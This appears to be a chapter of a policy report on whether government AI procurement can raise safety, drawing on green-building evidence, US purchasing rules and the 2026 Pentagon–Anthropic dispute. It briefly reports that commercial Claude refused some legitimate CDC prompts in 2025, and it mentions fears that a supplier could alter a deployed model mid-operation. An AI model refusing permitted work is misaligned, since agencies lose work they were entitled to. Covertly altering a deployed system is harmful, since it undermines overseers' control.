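Unlike a minimum standard, a procurement rule binds only the organisation that adopts it. If a city puts up only efficient buildings, or a ministry buys only AI systems that pass a certain test, everyone else can carry on as before. The hope is that suppliers will sell the better product to other customers too.

### What a large buyer can do

A test costs about the same however many people will use the product, so large buyers benefit more from testing. The chatbot user in the earlier example loses an average of only $30 a year by guessing which of two products makes fewer errors. A ministry with 50,000 such users would lose $1.5 million a year, enough to pay for a very thorough comparison.

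Large buyers are also better able to measure rare failures. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in 100 million answers takes about 300 million answers without one, more than an ordinary firm will ever get. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, plans to give three million staff access to AI models. If each of them got 100 answers a month, the department would have 300 million after one month, which would be enough provided somebody noticed any failures.

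A large buyer such as a ministry can also negotiate, whereas an individual has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The ministry can make the supplier report failures, compensate people the system harms, or give notice before replacing the model.

Government orders may also pay for a product that wouldn't otherwise exist. Suppose a safer version would cost a supplier $12 million to develop, cost nothing extra to supply, and be out of date after a year. A thousand firms like the one in the worked example, with a γ of 0.7, would each pay an extra $500 a month. That comes to $6 million over the year, so the supplier doesn't develop it. If government offices do as much work as 625 such firms, and the government pays the full $800 a month for the equivalent of each firm, that adds another $6 million. The supplier then breaks even, and the thousand firms can buy the safer version too.

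The government would have to make up nearly 40 percent of the market for this to work. About 26 percent would be enough if the government also counted the $600 of monthly harm to outsiders that the safer version prevents at each office. A government has more reason than a firm to count that harm, because many of the outsiders are its own citizens.

Big companies can use their purchasing in the same way. Many won't buy business software until the supplier shows them a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of the supplier's security controls. A supplier that pays for the audit to win a bank's business can then show the report to its other customers.

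### Efficient computers and green buildings

In 1993 President Clinton ordered US federal agencies to buy computers that qualified for the Energy Star label, then a year old. In 2001 President Bush told them to choose devices that draw no more than one watt on standby, where such devices were available and worth the money. A 2005 law required agencies to buy products with the Energy Star label or a similar federal designation, again with exceptions for cost and availability.

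Standby power was a good target because shoppers ignored it. Five wasted watts cost a household only about $5 a year, and no shop advertised the figure. Standby power fell over the following years, but it is hard to say how much of this the federal order caused. The EU, for example, set legal limits of one or two watts for many devices from 2010.

Better evidence comes from California. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, used data on 735 cities there from 2001 to 2008, when some city governments began requiring their own new buildings to meet a green standard. The standard was usually LEED, a private certification scheme that awards points for features such as efficient heating. These rules did not apply to private developers.

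Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so their developers might have put up green buildings without them. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 of these cities with 180 others that had similar populations and, as a sign of environmental taste, a similar share of Toyota Priuses on the road. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match.

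Cities with a procurement rule gained about 2.1 more private LEED registrations a year than the matched cities, which the researchers estimate is a 30 percent increase. The city governments themselves registered only about 0.56 extra buildings a year, so developers registered nearly four extra private buildings for each extra public one.

Private green building registrations also rose by 12 percent in neighbouring cities that had no purchasing rule. In cities with the rule, officials who like green buildings might also have given private ones faster permits, which would make the rule look more effective than it was, but those officials had no say over permits in the neighbouring cities.

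Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Architects and builders didn't want to train for LEED until developers asked for it, and developers didn't want to commit until enough people had the training. The rules guaranteed some work on public buildings, so more people trained. The results fit this explanation better than two others. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, and if they had worked by lowering suppliers' prices, they should have had more effect in small markets. Simcoe and Toffel found neither pattern.

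The evidence has some weak points. When Simcoe and Toffel followed cities over time, the increase in private registrations was statistically significant in neighbouring cities but not in the cities with the rules. Architects and builders in the neighbouring cities had also begun to earn LEED accreditation faster before the rules took effect. Registration also doesn't guarantee energy savings. Developers can earn LEED points by installing bike racks, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed.

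AI safety testing could be stuck in a similar deadlock. Independent laboratories won't invest in better tests until suppliers pay for them, and suppliers won't pay until customers ask for the results. A government that required these tests for its own purchases would give the laboratories their first steady work.

But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys a small share, the product brings its buyers few direct benefits, or the technology is already mature. Governments pay for 26 percent of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, and green buildings earn their owners higher rents. Private buyers would also benefit directly from AI that gives fewer wrong answers, but they would mostly not benefit from AI that refuses to help fraudsters, so they would have little reason to follow the government's example in buying it.

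### What AI sellers have to prove

The White House budget office sets purchasing rules for most of the US government. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies in the memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI without delay or excessive cost. The memorandum's requirements include monitoring a system's performance and avoiding dependence on one supplier, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Each agency's contract largely determines what a seller has to prove.

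A companion memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a benefit. The National Law Review reports that agencies must provide human oversight, offer appeals, and stop using systems that don't meet the minimum requirements. These duties fall on the agency, not the seller. An agency can waive them, but it must publish the waiver and its reasons.

The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, wants to put more obligations on sellers. In March 2026, it published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used to carry out a contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). It would also have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose".

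A revised version in June dropped that licence and excused sellers from documenting their trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The new clause covers data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). It was still a proposal on 20 July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

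The table compares these rules with some others.

| Rule | What the seller supplies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum on buying AI, April 2025 | Whatever the agency's contract requires | The agency, which has to monitor performance |
| US memorandum on "unbiased" AI, December 2025 | Usage policy, documentation of the model, a way to report bad answers | The agency, mostly from the seller's documents |
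| GSA draft clause, June 2026 | Safeguards for government data, with an exemption for trade secrets | The agency, if the clause becomes final |
| EU model clauses, March 2025 version for high-risk AI | Risk management, technical documentation, agreed levels of accuracy and security | The buyer, who can audit the seller; using the clauses is voluntary |
| UK procurement guidance, February 2025 | Answers to optional questions about its use of AI | The buyer |
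| California guidelines, 2024 | Notice that a product contains generative AI, and a factsheet about it | The department buying it, which assesses the risk |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, and much of the evidence comes from the seller. A careful agency can still write a limit into its contract and test whether the system meets it.

The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude before the military uses it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department and outside cloud companies test its security, give it prompts that mimic real work, and compare its answers with those from people and a baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests.

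### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Procurement rules make AI safer only if the buyer wants safer AI. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute over what the military could do with Claude.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

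That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

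Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and days later he formally designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI took Anthropic's place on the Pentagon deal, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

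The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials also worried that restrictions could interfere with operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had suggested that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception.

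Restrictions had already caused problems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts in 2025. Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and would endanger troops and civilians. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

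Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's actions in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company couldn't reach the model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked, but she objected to the much broader penalties.

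In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box" at an earlier hearing. But every advanced model is a black box, so this doesn't explain why the Pentagon should exclude one supplier and buy from its rivals.

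On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Krumins and Ligon (2026) list it as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case.

### Did the Pentagon want less safety?

The dispute doesn't quite show that the Pentagon preferred a less safe product. The two restrictions were contractual promises. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do, so removing them would not have changed the model.

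The restriction on surveillance mostly protected people other than the buyer, as a refusal to help with fraud does, so the Pentagon had little to gain from it. More reliable weapons would have benefited the Pentagon's own troops, and on that issue the two sides disagreed mainly about who should judge when the technology was ready.

The January strategy is stronger evidence. In it, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He made it a primary criterion for choosing suppliers that new models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that could waive any requirement not written into law.

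Adopting new models quickly may also improve safety, since newer models are often more reliable, and the strategy describes them as becoming "more robust every day". But 30 days leaves little time to check whether a particular model is more reliable. A supplier that wanted to spend an extra two months testing a model after its release would be at a disadvantage.

### How customers responded

Most people who reacted to the dispute could gain from the restrictions on military use only as citizens, so their reaction is a rare hint of whether AI customers care about harm outside their own use.

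American uninstalls of OpenAI's ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent on 28 February, the day after the ban, according to the analytics company Sensor Tower (2026). Over the first four days, daily uninstalls averaged about three times the previous month's level. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

These figures show that many people noticed, but not how much they cared. Switching between free apps costs nothing, and Sensor Tower's figures cover only the first few days. Some people may have switched to protest against Trump. Claude was also doing well before the dispute. According to Anthropic, cited in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, it had been among the top ten iPhone apps almost every day since early February. ChatGPT still led on Android phones.

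Anthropic also said its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Subscriptions are better evidence than downloads, but the company didn't say how many subscribers joined after 27 February or why.

It is also hard to tell how much business Anthropic lost. A week after the ban, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, assured customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Defense News reports that the company later said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic had a reason to play down the damage when reassuring customers and to emphasise it when suing the government.

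### The limits of buying power

Governments may buy too little AI to change what suppliers make. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Amodei says Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it could evidently afford to lose one contract. The larger threat was that other federal agencies and military contractors would have to stop using Claude, and an ordinary customer can't threaten that.

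A government that did want safer AI might end up paying for paperwork, because a supplier can write a usage policy and a model description without making the model any safer. Similarly, a property developer can earn LEED points for bike racks, which don't make the building more energy efficient. Simcoe and Toffel also warn that products may cluster just above a sharp pass mark, as refrigerators did with Energy Star. An agency could reduce both problems by measuring models' error rates on its own tasks and giving bidders credit for each improvement instead of setting a single pass mark.

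Demanding rules can also favour large suppliers. The government took 18 months to vet Anthropic before it could work on secret projects, and a small company may not be able to wait that long for its first order. Suppliers are also hard to replace once the government uses their products. The Pentagon gave its offices about six months to replace Anthropic's products, even after declaring the company a danger to national security. Simcoe and Toffel see a related danger with LEED, which is that a public rule may commit everyone to a standard that isn't the best one.

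The officials who choose the product may also have little reason to care about its failures. The research on cars found that government fleets hardly respond to fuel prices. This may be partly because the people who choose the vehicles don't pay for the fuel. The Pentagon's strategy could create the same problem with AI. Officials have to report every month on how quickly they deploy it, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use it and how it affects their missions. An official who rushes out an unreliable system will immediately look good on speed. The errors may show up in the mission figures later, or may harm civilians whom those figures don't count.

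Civilian agencies must publish waivers for high-impact AI, so outsiders can at least see which offices have skipped a safeguard. But the budget office's rules exclude national security systems, so the Pentagon doesn't have to publish waivers for the AI in its weapons.
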